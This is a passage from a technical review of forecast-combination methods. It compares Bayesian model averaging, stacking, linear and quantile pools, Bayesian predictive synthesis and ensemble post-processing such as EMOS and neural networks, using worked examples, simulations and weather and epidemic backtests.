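A retrospective comparison tested four ways of weighting forecasts of hospital admissions one week ahead from the 2023–24 FluSight competition, using only teams that had submitted every week. The proposed method, with a flat prior, had the best average CRPS in 31 of 53 regions and 14 of 29 weeks. BMA came first in 17 regions, and equal weights came last in 36. These rankings do not measure the size of the advantage, but they show that weights based on recent performance can beat equal weights when forecasters differ in skill.

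*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* uses prior weights that penalize overoptimistic models, as mentioned earlier. The analyst estimates how much better each model fits its training data than new data, by cross-validation or from the number of parameters, and makes the prior weight of model k proportional to exp(−optimismₖ). If the optimism is 1 for one model and 4 for another, their prior weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The final weights w minimize

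Σ wₖ log(wₖ / prior weightₖ) − Σ log(pooled density at yᵢ).

The first term does not grow with the sample but the second does, so the prior matters most in short records, where the paper reports the largest advantage over stacking. The paper weights the two terms equally so that, if the method had to put all the weight on one model, it would choose the model with the best fit after subtracting optimism. The paper's experiments use five-fold cross-validation, which a forecaster would have to replace with a backtest.

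Stacking does not always improve the forecast, even when BMA has collapsed. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models from a verbal description of each of three problems. The problems were to predict annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in US counties, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. They chose the stacking weights with a penalty for departing from the BMA weights.

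| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Log score, BMA | Log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.76 and 0.24 | 5.983 | 5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.59 and 0.41 | 370.340 | 370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 177.922 | 177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight across models but predicted no better than BMA. Bhide and colleagues consider the spread a more faithful representation of model uncertainty, though they acknowledge that their experiments don't establish this. The data are not time series and the test sets are tiny, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting in general. Still, it is a reason not to judge a method by how evenly it distributes the weights, because dividing weight between two models that make similar predictions barely changes the combined forecast.

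### Weights that follow current conditions

Constant weights assume that each model is as useful in a crisis as in a calm period. Li, Kang and Li (2021), in *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features*, let the weights depend on features of the recent series, such as its volatility. With two models, the weight of Model A could be

wₜ = exp(β₀ + β₁xₜ) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁xₜ)),

where xₜ is the volatility over the last few quarters. If β₀ is 1 and β₁ is −2, Model A's weight is 0.65 when volatility is 0.2 and 0.12 when it is 1.5. Li and colleagues choose the coefficients to give the pool the best log score on past forecasts, combined with a prior. If the features have no effect, the method reduces to Geweke and Amisano's constant weights. It can respond as soon as conditions change, whereas dynamic model averaging has to wait until a model's scores deteriorate. It also has more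 coefficients to estimate, so Li and colleagues add a procedure for selecting which features to keep.

Other methods let the weights change over time without specifying a cause. Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, build on a model in which the weights follow a hidden random process that the forecaster updates after each outcome. They add a term for diversity, which raises the weight of a model whose forecasts differ from the others. Diversity can be measured before the outcome is known because it depends only on the forecasts. A model's forecasts may also differ because the model is bad, so Luo and colleagues estimate the effect of diversity from the data. They found it consistently positive in their simulations and economic applications.

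### Why pooling calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Better weights cannot remove every fault of a linear pool. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the outcome is normal with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the eight candidates are normal with the same standard deviation and means of 1 to 8. BMA converges to the model with mean 3. The best linear pool puts about 0.62 on that model and 0.38 on the one with mean 4, which cuts the excess log score from 0.08 to 0.01. But the pool's standard deviation is 1.11, because any mixture of these candidates with the right mean is too wide.

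The reason is that any linear pool, like BMA, adds the variance between the models to the variance within them. To draw a value from the pool, first choose model i with probability wᵢ, then draw from its distribution, which has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The mean of the pool is μ̄ = Σ wᵢμᵢ, and the average square of a draw is Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²). Subtracting μ̄² gives

variance of the pool = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²,

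because Σ wᵢμᵢ² − μ̄² equals the last sum. Call the first sum V and the second, the disagreement between the means, D. For Models A and B with equal weights, V is 0.625 and D is 0.25, so the standard deviation is √0.875, or about 0.94.

Disagreement has the opposite effect on the error of the pooled mean. For any outcome y,

(y − μ̄)² = Σ wᵢ(y − μᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)².

Suppose each model's variance matches its squared error on average. Let V be the average of the models' variances and D the average squared distance of their means from the pooled mean, both weighted as in the pool. The pooled mean then has an average squared error of V − D, because the models' errors partly cancel. But the pool's variance is V + D, because it counts the models' disagreement as additional uncertainty.

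*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved a version of this result for forecasts of any shape. The PIT of a linear pool is the weighted average of the models' PITs. A calibrated model's PIT is uniform, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. An average of such variables has a smaller variance unless they are all identical. The pool's PIT values therefore cluster towards the middle, so the pool is overdispersed with any positive weights.

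They illustrated this with three calibrated forecasters who share some information but each know one thing the others do not. They fitted the combinations to 500 cases and tested them on another 500.

| Forecast | Root mean variance | Variance of the PIT | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 1.73 | 0.085 | 1.99 |
| Linear pool | 1.94 | 0.066 | 1.92 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.62 | 0.081 | 1.89 |
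| Beta-transformed pool | 1.57 | 0.084 | 1.89 |

The formula above gives a typical error of about 1.56 for the linear pool's mean, less than the 1.94 its forecasts implied. The pool still had a better log score than any single forecaster, so a miscalibrated combination can be worth using.

A regression on the three forecast means would do better still, with a standard deviation of about 1.43. Its coefficients would be 0.48, 0.48 and 0.57, which add up to 1.52. Each forecaster is cautious about what they do not know, so when all three expect a high value for partly separate reasons, the combined forecast should be higher than their average, which a linear pool cannot achieve.

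In many applications, the individual models' predictive distributions are too narrow, so the extra width from linear pooling helps. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this partly explains the success of linear pools. The benefit is not guaranteed, because if the distributions are too narrow and nearly identical, the pool will be too narrow as well.

### Correcting the spread

The spread-adjusted pool multiplies the width of every component by a constant c before mixing. In the simulation, the fitted c was 0.78.

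The beta-transformed pool adjusts the combined CDF instead:

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + w_K F_K(y)),

where B is the CDF of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, nothing changes. If they are equal and greater than 1, B pushes probabilities below one half towards 0 and those above one half towards 1, which narrows the forecast. With equal weights, Models A and B give a 26% chance of inflation above 3 percent. Setting α and β to 1.5 lowers it to 21%. Unequal values of α and β can also correct a bias.

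Gneiting and Ranjan estimate α, β and the weights together by optimizing the log score on past forecasts. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) uses the CRPS instead.

For continuous forecasts that cover the same range as the outcomes, Gneiting and Ranjan prove that some choice of α and β gives the PIT the correct variance. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) concludes from this that the combined forecast will be calibrated, but that does not follow, since a PIT histogram can have the correct variance without being flat. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) allows more complicated corrections by mixing several beta transformations, each with its own weights for the models.

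All these corrections need enough past forecasts to estimate the additional parameters. Wang and colleagues cite case studies by Baran and Lerch in which nonlinear pools performed about as well as the simple linear pool.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

A linear pool averages the models' probabilities for the same value, while quantile averaging averages their values at the same probability. The 90% quantiles of Models A and B are 2.64 and 4.28, so quantile averaging gives a 90% quantile of 3.46. If the models' distributions are normal, the result is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs.

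The logarithmic pool multiplies densities instead of adding them. Its density is proportional to f₁(y)^w₁ × … × f_K(y)^w_K. With equal weights, the three methods give:

| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 80% interval | 1.46 to 3.84 | 1.54 to 3.46 | 1.39 to 3.01 |
| Probability of inflation above 3 | 26% | 25% | 10% |
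| Probability of inflation above 4 | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |

With the same weights, quantile averaging and the linear pool give forecasts with the same mean. The standard deviation from quantile averaging is at most the weighted average of the models' standard deviations, and that from the linear pool is at least this average, so quantile averaging never gives the larger standard deviation. The two methods can give very different tail probabilities. For a central bank worried about inflation above 4 percent, the linear pool would put the risk nearly four times as high as quantile averaging would.

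Wang and colleagues report that Lichtendahl and others, and later Busetti, compared simple linear pools with simple averages of quantiles and generally preferred the quantile averages. Quantile averaging suits models whose forecast distributions are each about wide enough and that disagree mainly because of their own errors. Unlike the linear pool, it does not count this disagreement as uncertainty, but the combined forecast can still be somewhat too wide because the method does not account for errors cancelling out. Quantile averaging is also convenient when forecasters publish only a list of quantiles.

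The linear pool is better when the models are overconfident, or when their disagreement reflects distinct possibilities. If two models forecast 0 and 10 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1, quantile averaging produces a single peak at 5, as EMOS did in the cold-front example, and gives almost no probability to temperatures near 0 or 10.

Quantile averaging also allows different weights at each probability level, for instance when one model forecasts the centre of the distribution well and another the tails. This multiplies the number of weights to estimate, and the combined quantiles may cross and need sorting.

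The logarithmic pool gives sharp forecasts more influence, which is why its mean is closer to Model A's. If any model with a positive weight assigns zero density to an outcome, the pool does too, however high the density under the other models. This makes the pool risky when some of the models may be overconfident.

### Treating forecasts as data

None of these pools takes direct account of how the models' errors are related. An older Bayesian approach does so by treating each forecast as a noisy measurement of the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a version from 1981 by Winkler, in which the errors are jointly normal with mean zero and the forecaster has no other information. For Models A and B, the combined forecast depends strongly on the correlation between their errors:

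| Correlation of errors | Weight of Model A | Weight of Model B | Combined mean | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 | 0.45 |

With a correlation of 0.5, Model B adds nothing to the more precise Model A. With a correlation of 0.8, Model B's higher forecast suggests that a shared error has pushed both forecasts up, so the combined mean lies below both. The standard deviation of the combined forecast does not depend on how far apart the two forecasts are. It would be the same if Model B had forecast 8 percent, although such a large gap should make the forecaster doubt the assumptions.

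Bayesian predictive synthesis, which McAlinn and West adapted to time series in 2019, allows the biases and the relationships between models to change. In its usual form, a forecast for the next quarter takes three steps:

1. Draw a value from each model's predictive distribution, say x₁ from Model A and x₂ from Model B.
2. Draw inflation from a normal distribution with mean θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and variance v.
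3. Repeat many times, each time with a different plausible set of coefficients.

If the coefficients were known to be −0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and v were 0.1, the combined mean would be −0.2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The variance would be 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.44, giving a standard deviation of 0.66. Uncertainty about the coefficients would add to the variance.

The coefficients follow random walks, and the forecaster updates them after each outcome. If both models start to forecast too high, θ₀ can fall to correct the bias. Because the forecaster estimates all the coefficients jointly, a model whose forecasts largely repeat another's need not have much extra influence. The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1.

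Step 2 can take other forms. If it selects one of the drawn values with fixed probabilities, the method becomes a linear pool. McAlinn and West show that BMA is also a special case. This flexibility makes the method harder to use, because the forecaster must choose how quickly the coefficients may drift and estimate the coefficients by simulation. McAlinn and West also recommend a separate synthesis for each horizon, because a model's bias one quarter ahead may differ from its bias four quarters ahead.

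## What simulations with a known truth show

In a simulation, the designer chooses the true distribution and draws the outcomes from it. They can therefore measure how far each forecast is from the truth, as in the experiment with four forecasters whose PIT histograms were all flat. They can also repeat the simulation thousands of times, which reduces the effect of chance. In a backtest, 17 forecasts are too few to tell whether a small difference in score is real. The designer can also change one condition and leave the rest alone, for example by adding the true model to the list of candidates.

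### BMA and stacking, with and without the true model

Yao and colleagues compared the methods in their example with eight candidate models, none of which has the true mean of 3.4. They repeated the experiment 500 times and scored each combination on 200 new outcomes. Stacking had a better average log score than BMA except in extremely small samples.

BMA does badly here because it often puts nearly all the weight on one model too soon, although the best pool uses both. After n observations, the log odds for the model with mean 3 against the model with mean 4 average 0.1n, with a standard deviation of √n. With 100 observations, both figures are 10. BMA then gives more weight to the worse model in about 16% of samples, and in about 86% it gives one of the two models more than 95% of the weight.

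In a variant with 15 observations, Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the model with mean 4. BMA's forecasts got worse, while stacking's forecasts stayed essentially the same.

Their second experiment uses regressions with 15 predictors, all of which affect the outcome. The predictors explain 80% of its variance, and the true coefficients range from about 0.11 to 0.76. Sample sizes run from 5 to 200, with 100 repetitions, and there are two lists of candidates:

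- In the M-open version, each of the 15 models uses a single predictor, so none is true. Stacking had the best log score even in small samples. The version of pseudo-BMA that averages over random reweightings came out ahead of the plain version, which performed about as well as BMA. BMA was better than choosing one model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew.
- In the M-closed version, the first model uses one predictor, the second uses two, and so on up to the true model with all 15. In large samples, almost every method settled on the true model. The exceptions were BMA and selection by marginal likelihood, which predicted much worse.

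The second result is surprising because BMA should do best when the true model is on the list. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the priors. They gave each coefficient an independent normal prior with a standard deviation at least four times the largest true coefficient. For the full model, this implies that the predicted mean varies from case to case with a standard deviation of at least 12, when the true figure is 2. Priors this wide lower the marginal likelihood of the larger models. With enough data, BMA should still find the true model, because the penalty for a wide prior grows much more slowly than the gain in fit. The experiment is therefore evidence against BMA with carelessly wide priors in samples of up to 200.

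Simulations by Riha and colleagues support this reading. The good results for large models with predictively consistent priors held in logistic regression, stepwise selection of predictors and nonlinear curve fitting, and the occasional losses in predictive performance were mostly negligible. Selecting a smaller model sometimes made the forecasts worse. But no single prior suited every case. In a simulated medical trial where the treatment effect was unrelated to the other coefficients, a prior that tied them together could harm the predictions.

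Stacking has its own weakness in small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their approximation to leave-one-out scores was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. A regression with 16 parameters would therefore need at least about 80 observations, or 20 years of quarterly data.

A mixture model estimates the weights and the models' parameters together, while stacking fits the models first. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, the published version of the same paper. The outcome depended on three predictors, and each of the three candidate models used one of them. With 3 to 50 observations, the mixture model predicted worse than stacking in every case and took about 30 times as long to run. It may do better with more data.

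The observations in the regression experiments are independent, so leave-one-out validation is a fair test there, although it would not be for a time series.

### Ensemble BMA on good and bad ensembles

The weather version of BMA was designed for ensembles that are too narrow. To test whether it would make a good ensemble's forecasts worse, Raftery and colleagues replaced their temperature data with simulated values, keeping the five members and the 25-day training window. The members were centred on the true mean for that place and day in three of the six ensembles and were unrelated to the outcome in the other three.

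The table compares the range of the five members, which should contain two thirds of outcomes, with BMA's 66.7% interval.

| Simulated ensemble | Coverage of ensemble range | Coverage of BMA interval | Width of ensemble range | Width of BMA interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, calibrated | 66.7% | 71.7% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Informative, too narrow | 22.8% | 68.4% | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Informative, too wide | 91.3% | 72.0% | 22.3 | 8.2 |
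| Uninformative, calibrated | 66.7% | 66.9% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Uninformative, too narrow | 41.5% | 66.4% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Uninformative, too wide | 84.6% | 66.5% | 4.7 | 1.9 |

BMA did little harm to the calibrated ensemble, though its intervals were slightly too wide. They were also too wide for the overdispersed ensemble, as one would expect from a mixture whose variance always includes the variance between its members, but the error was small compared with that of the raw ensemble. For the uninformative ensembles, the regression coefficients on the members fell to nearly zero, and BMA forecast the long-run distribution of the outcome, which is the best possible forecast when the members contain no information.

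The paper describes the informative ensembles as having a quarter and four times the true variance, but the reported ranges fit a quarter and four times the true standard deviation. This makes the test harsher than described.

The test was easy in another respect, because the members of the narrow ensemble all lay close to the true mean and BMA only had to widen the forecast. Its interval was 4.8 wide, while a forecaster who knew the true distribution would have needed about 4.6. The members of a real ensemble often share an error and cluster around the wrong value. BMA can still widen the forecast then, but it can't recover information the members lack.

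### A small chaotic atmosphere

Meteorologists also test methods on the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations for an imaginary weather variable at points around a circle of latitude. In its simplest form, the value X at point k changes at the rate

dXₖ/dt = Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂) − Xₖ + F.

The first term passes energy between neighbouring points, the second damps the motion, and the constant F drives it. If F is large enough, the system is chaotic, so two runs with almost identical starting values soon diverge. The ensemble's errors arise from these dynamics, whereas in the previous experiment someone had to choose a distribution for them. The analyst can generate a record of any length.

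The meteorologist Daniel Wilks used this system to compare a suite of methods for correcting ensembles, both with each other and with the raw share of members that forecast an event. *Comparison of ensemble-MOS methods in the Lorenz '96 setting* (2006) names three as the most promising:

- Logistic regression estimates the probability that the outcome is below a chosen threshold, with a separate equation for each threshold. Like separate quantile regressions, these equations can contradict each other.
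- Ensemble dressing places a small distribution around each member and averages them. Raftery and colleagues note that their BMA can be viewed as a form of dressing, but one that allows members from different sources to have different weights.
- Linear regression with an error variance that depends on the ensemble variance is the approach used in EMOS.

The experiment helped narrow the choice of methods, but it didn't single out one way of building the distribution, because the three methods make quite different assumptions. Wilks and Hamill then tested three promising methods on several decades of real weather forecasts in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*.

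### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights often beat theoretically optimal weights, even though they ignore past accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error in estimating weights from a limited number of past forecasts. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive the effect of that error mathematically.

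Take two unbiased point forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first has a fixed weight w, the error variance of the combination is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Suppose σ₁ is 1, σ₂ is 1.1 and ρ is 0.5. The best weight for the first forecast is 0.59, which gives a variance of 0.818. Equal weights give 0.828, so knowing the best weight exactly would reduce the variance by only 0.010.

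In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the weight. If the estimate is independent of the new forecasts, its error adds

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the forecasts).

With 20 past forecasts, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.19, and the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 1.11. Estimation therefore adds about 0.041, four times what the best weight could save. A weight of one half is only 0.09 from the best weight, closer than the estimate typically gets.

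The added variance is roughly the minimum variance divided by the number of past forecasts. This approximation is crude in very short records. The next table uses it to vary the second forecaster's skill.

| σ₂ | Best weight of first forecast | Variance, equal weights | Variance, weights from 20 past forecasts | Variance, weights from 100 past forecasts | Past forecasts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
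| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.788 | 0.758 | never |
| 1.10 | 0.59 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 82 |
| 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 15 |
| 1.50 | 0.86 | 1.188 | 1.013 | 0.974 | 4 |

When one forecaster's typical error is 10% larger than the other's, it takes about 20 years of quarterly data for estimated weights to improve the combined forecast, but four years are enough when the error is 25% larger.

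Claeskens and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with a million repetitions. Each value in the series depended on the previous two. One forecast used only the latest value, and the other used only the value before it. The weights for combining them were estimated from 30 observations. The forecasts used the true parameters, so only the weights contained estimation error.

| Larger error variance divided by smaller | Equal weights | Estimated optimal weights | Estimated weights that ignore correlation |
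|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.222 | 1.269 | 1.224 |
| 1.32 | 1.464 | 1.464 | 1.441 |
| 1.64 | 1.772 | 1.672 | 1.675 |
| 2.27 | 2.706 | 2.284 | 2.320 |

The entries are error variances of the combined forecast. When the two forecasts were equally good, estimating the optimal weights raised the variance by 3.8%, close to the roughly 3.3% that the approximation predicts. The estimated weights reduced the variance by almost 16% when the forecasts differed most in skill.

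Claeskens and colleagues also point out that estimating the weights can bias the combination even if both forecasts are unbiased. This happens if the estimated weight is correlated with the difference between the forecasts. The bias was negligible in their simulation.

The last column shows a useful compromise that Smith and Wallis also support. It weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its error variance and ignores the correlation between the errors. When σ₂ = 1.1, the rule's target weight is 0.55, which is not quite optimal, but with 20 past forecasts the estimated weight has a standard error of only about 0.10. The total excess variance is about 0.013, compared with 0.041 for the estimated optimal weight and 0.010 for equal weights.

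Estimating weights reduces accuracy more when there are more forecasts to combine. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, put the relative loss of accuracy at (m − 1)/T for m forecasts and T past observations, under conditions that favour estimation. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, the loss is 6%. To test whether the gain from optimal weights could exceed this loss, they drew random correlations between the forecasts' errors, assuming equal accuracy and no negative correlations or weights. The potential gain was smaller than the estimation loss in nearly all the draws with 100 observations, and in about 90% with 200.

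Equal weights do worse when the list contains many near-duplicates. Elliott and Liao simulated this by giving some forecasts independent errors and making the rest highly correlated with one another. The best combination averages the independent forecasts and drops the others. They compared equal weights and estimated weights with a third method, which averages whichever subset did best in the past. With eight forecasts and 100 observations, the average squared errors were:

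| Independent forecasts | Redundant forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Best past subset | Perfect weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 | 1.500 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 | 1.143 |

Both data-based methods did better than equal weights when there were six redundant forecasts, but worse when there was only one. The second case is more relevant because forecasters can often remove obvious duplicates before combining.

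These calculations concern point forecasts and squared error, but weights for whole distributions are also imprecise when the record is short, as in the coin-toss example. Stacking can therefore be expected to beat an equal mixture only when the record is long or the models differ clearly.

### The designer picks the truth

A simulation measures the loss from a mistake only under the conditions its designer chose. Yao and colleagues proposed stacking for cases where no candidate model is true, and their first example is such a case. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a different design could favour another method, and the simulations don't show how often each situation occurs in practice. Their lists had 3, 8 or 15 models, far fewer than the 16,384 regressions for US inflation, which are so many that some will look good by luck.

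Most of these experiments also keep the true process fixed, so a model that forecast well in the past keeps forecasting well. Hendry and Clements show that combining forecasts is likely to help when the process shifts suddenly and the models are wrong in different ways, and that a plain average may then beat estimated weights.

In the two-forecast example with σ₂ = 1.25, using the exact best weight of 0.71 lowers the error variance by 0.060 compared with equal weights. If the two forecasters then swap levels of skill, keeping that weight raises the error variance by 0.181 compared with equal weights, three times as much. This ratio is the same whatever the original difference in skill, so even perfectly estimated weights do worse on average than equal ones if the skills are reversed more than a quarter of the time.

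## What tests on archived data show

A backtest scores forecasts against real outcomes instead of simulated ones. Analysts don't know the best achievable score on real data, so they can only compare methods with one another. Weather services have the richest archives, because they store their forecasts and check them daily against observations from hundreds of stations. Economists get only one growth figure per quarter. Day-ahead electricity markets fall in between, with 24 hourly prices a day in most studies.

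### The Pacific Northwest ensemble

BMA and EMOS had their first weather backtests on the same material, the 48-hour forecasts of the five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble from the first half of 2000. Both papers excluded the first 63 days from the test, which left 39 days between 24 April and 30 June. The members' own errors are identical in the two papers, so the test cases appear to be the same. For temperature, in kelvin, the results were:

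| Forecast | CRPS | Log score | Typical error of the mean | Coverage of 66.7% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.07 | 21.45 | 3.18 | 28.7% | 2.5 |
| Ensemble with each member's bias corrected | 1.89 | 15.50 | 2.95 | 31.1% | 2.4 |
| BMA | 1.62 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 66.9% | 5.3 |
| EMOS | 1.61 | 2.49 | 2.91 | 68.6% | 5.4 |

Gneiting and colleagues scored the raw and bias-corrected ensembles by fitting a normal distribution to the five members. The log scores, 21 and 15, were high because the outcome often fell many standard deviations from such a narrow forecast.

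Correcting the members' biases improved the mean but barely changed coverage, because the members were still too close together. BMA and EMOS roughly doubled the width of the interval, which accounted for most of the improvement in the CRPS.

Raftery and colleagues report that BMA's point forecast had a typical error of 2.94, 7% below the best member's 3.15. Bias correction explains most of this gain. After correction, the best member's error was 3.01 and the plain average of the corrected members had an error of 2.95, so the BMA weights hardly improved the point forecast. Dropping the member with the lowest weight left BMA's CRPS unchanged at 1.62. The ensemble's operators removed that member in August 2000, shortly after the test period.

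BMA's 90% intervals for temperature were 9.6 kelvin wide on average, 66% narrower than climatology's 28.3 kelvin. This climatology was easy to beat because it used a single distribution for all stations and dates, so a mountain pass in January and a valley in June got the same interval. Sea-level pressure is a fairer comparison because it depends much less on altitude and season. BMA's 90% intervals for pressure were 8.3 millibars wide, still 62% narrower than climatology's 21.8 millibars.

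A calibrated forecast can be narrower than the raw ensemble. In 28% of the pressure forecasts, the EMOS interval was narrower than the range of the five members, even though the ensemble was too narrow on average. The members disagreed strongly on those days, but in past data strong disagreement was a poor predictor of the size of the error.

### BMA against EMOS

BMA and EMOS differ in CRPS by 0.01, which is less than 1%, and neither paper tested whether the difference could be due to chance. *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (Baran, Horányi and Nemoda, 2013) compared the two directly on 42-hour forecasts for ten Hungarian cities, from spring 2012 to March 2013. The Hungarian ensemble has 11 members, so its range should contain 83.3% of outcomes.

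| | CRPS, temperature | Coverage, temperature | CRPS, wind speed | Coverage, wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.228 | 60.5% | 0.803 | 68.2% |
| EMOS | 1.067 | 86.1% | 0.743 | 88.3% |
| BMA, normal components | 1.080 | 83.3% | | |
| BMA, gamma components | | | 0.761 | 82.0% |
| BMA, truncated normal components | | | 0.698 | 85.1% |

For temperature, EMOS had a CRPS about 1% lower than BMA's, while BMA had narrower intervals with almost exactly the right coverage. For wind speed, the better version of BMA outperformed EMOS by 6%, but the gamma version did worse than EMOS. Baran and colleagues attribute this to the gamma version's simpler bias correction, which made its point forecasts less accurate than those of the raw ensemble.

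BMA's 6% advantage over EMOS in CRPS is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. The medians of both forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.04 metres per second, and the EMOS intervals were only 7% wider. For a normal forecast, overstating the standard deviation by as much as 15% raises the expected CRPS by only 0.5%, so the extra width can't explain the gap. It would be unwise to prefer BMA for wind based on this result alone.

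The slides *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting via Bayesian Model Averaging and EMOS* (Raftery, 2009), by one of the inventors of both methods, also describe the two methods' results for temperature and wind speed as similar, but add that EMOS was hard to apply to rainfall and wind direction. In preliminary work, ECMWF, the European weather centre, tried several calibration methods and got the best results from EMOS for every variable.

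BMA can be unstable because it has more parameters to estimate. In *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*, Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues (2007) applied it to 16 members at 21 Canadian stations over a year, fitting each station and lead time separately. With a 40-day window and a full regression for each member, each fit has 48 parameters (32 regression coefficients, 15 free weights and a variance) to estimate from 40 observed temperatures.

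At Montreal, the BMA weights could change a great deal from one day to the next, even though only one of the 40 training days had changed. The members with the most weight also differed between neighbouring lead times, and occasionally a single member received nearly all the weight. Despite the unstable weights, BMA's 90% intervals were significantly narrower than those of a simple normal distribution around the corrected forecast, with similar overall accuracy. Bias correction alone beat climatology out to ten days, and BMA improved on bias correction alone. Climatology was harder to beat here than in the Pacific Northwest because it was specific to the station and the day of the year.

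Wind speed needs more care than temperature because it can't be negative and its distribution is skewed. *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery, 2010) uses gamma components to forecast daily maximum wind speed at airports in the Pacific Northwest. It reports that the forecasts were calibrated and sharp, based on 35,230 observations from 340 days, all rounded to whole knots.

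Schulz and Lerch (2021) note in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* that EMOS and BMA tend to perform equally well, and that EMOS became more widely used because it is simpler.

### Neural networks and extra predictors

Standard EMOS uses only the ensemble's forecasts of the variable being predicted. A temperature forecast could also use the ensemble's forecasts of cloud cover, humidity and soil moisture, or the station's altitude, but adding dozens of predictors to the two equations makes overfitting more likely. Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, therefore used a neural network to compute the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and trained it to minimize the CRPS.

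Rasp and Lerch tested a neural network on ECMWF's 48-hour temperature forecasts for German stations. The training data, from 2007 to 2015, contain 1.6 million pairs of forecasts and observations, and the test data, from 2016, contain 182,218. The network significantly outperformed the benchmarks, which included EMOS and quantile regression forests. Rasp and Lerch attribute the improvement to the additional predictors and to a set of learned numbers for each station, which allow one network to adapt to local errors.

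Schulz and Lerch ran a broader test on wind gusts, with eight methods, 175 German stations and lead times of up to 21 hours. All eight produced calibrated forecasts. Methods that used predictors besides the gust forecasts scored significantly better than those that did not, and neural networks that adapt to each station did best. The choice of distribution mattered much less, and EMOS gave nearly the same results with three different families. Fitting by likelihood instead of CRPS also made little difference.

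*Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) separates the effect of the network from that of the predictors. It compares EMOS with three kinds of network given the same inputs, first only the mean and standard deviation of the temperature ensemble, then 41 predictors. With only the mean and standard deviation, EMOS fitted separately at each station had a CRPS 15% lower than a simple network trained on all stations together. With 41 predictors, and boosting to select among them for EMOS, the two methods' CRPS values were within 1% of each other. The network's advantage in earlier work therefore came largely from its additional predictors.

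Lakatos also tested the methods at stations whose observations were excluded from training, to reflect forecasting for a village without a weather station. At these stations, local EMOS used the coefficients of the station with the most similar forecasts. The table shows the CRPS for temperature with the long list of predictors, from March to December 2016.

| Method | 69 stations used in training | 30 stations left out |
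|---|---|---|
| Local EMOS with boosting | 0.782 | 1.066 |
| Simple network | 0.790 | 0.874 |
| Graph network | 0.769 | 0.945 |
| Transformer | 0.760 | 0.869 |
| Linear pool of EMOS and transformer | 0.734 | 0.871 |
| The same pool, with weights by altitude | 0.734 | 0.861 |

The graph network passes information between stations less than 50 km apart. It did badly at the Feldberg, a summit at 1,490 metres, perhaps because it linked stations by distance and ignored altitude. The transformer instead learns which stations to compare.

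At the stations used in training, the pool beat both of its components, by 6% and 3%. EMOS corrects for each station's habitual errors and the transformer makes better use of the other predictors, so their mistakes partly cancel. The pool was less useful at the other stations. Its weights came from stations where local EMOS works well, so they gave EMOS too much influence where it doesn't. Using separate weights for low, medium and high stations reduced this problem, but the pool of EMOS and the simple network still scored worse than the network alone (0.881 against 0.874).

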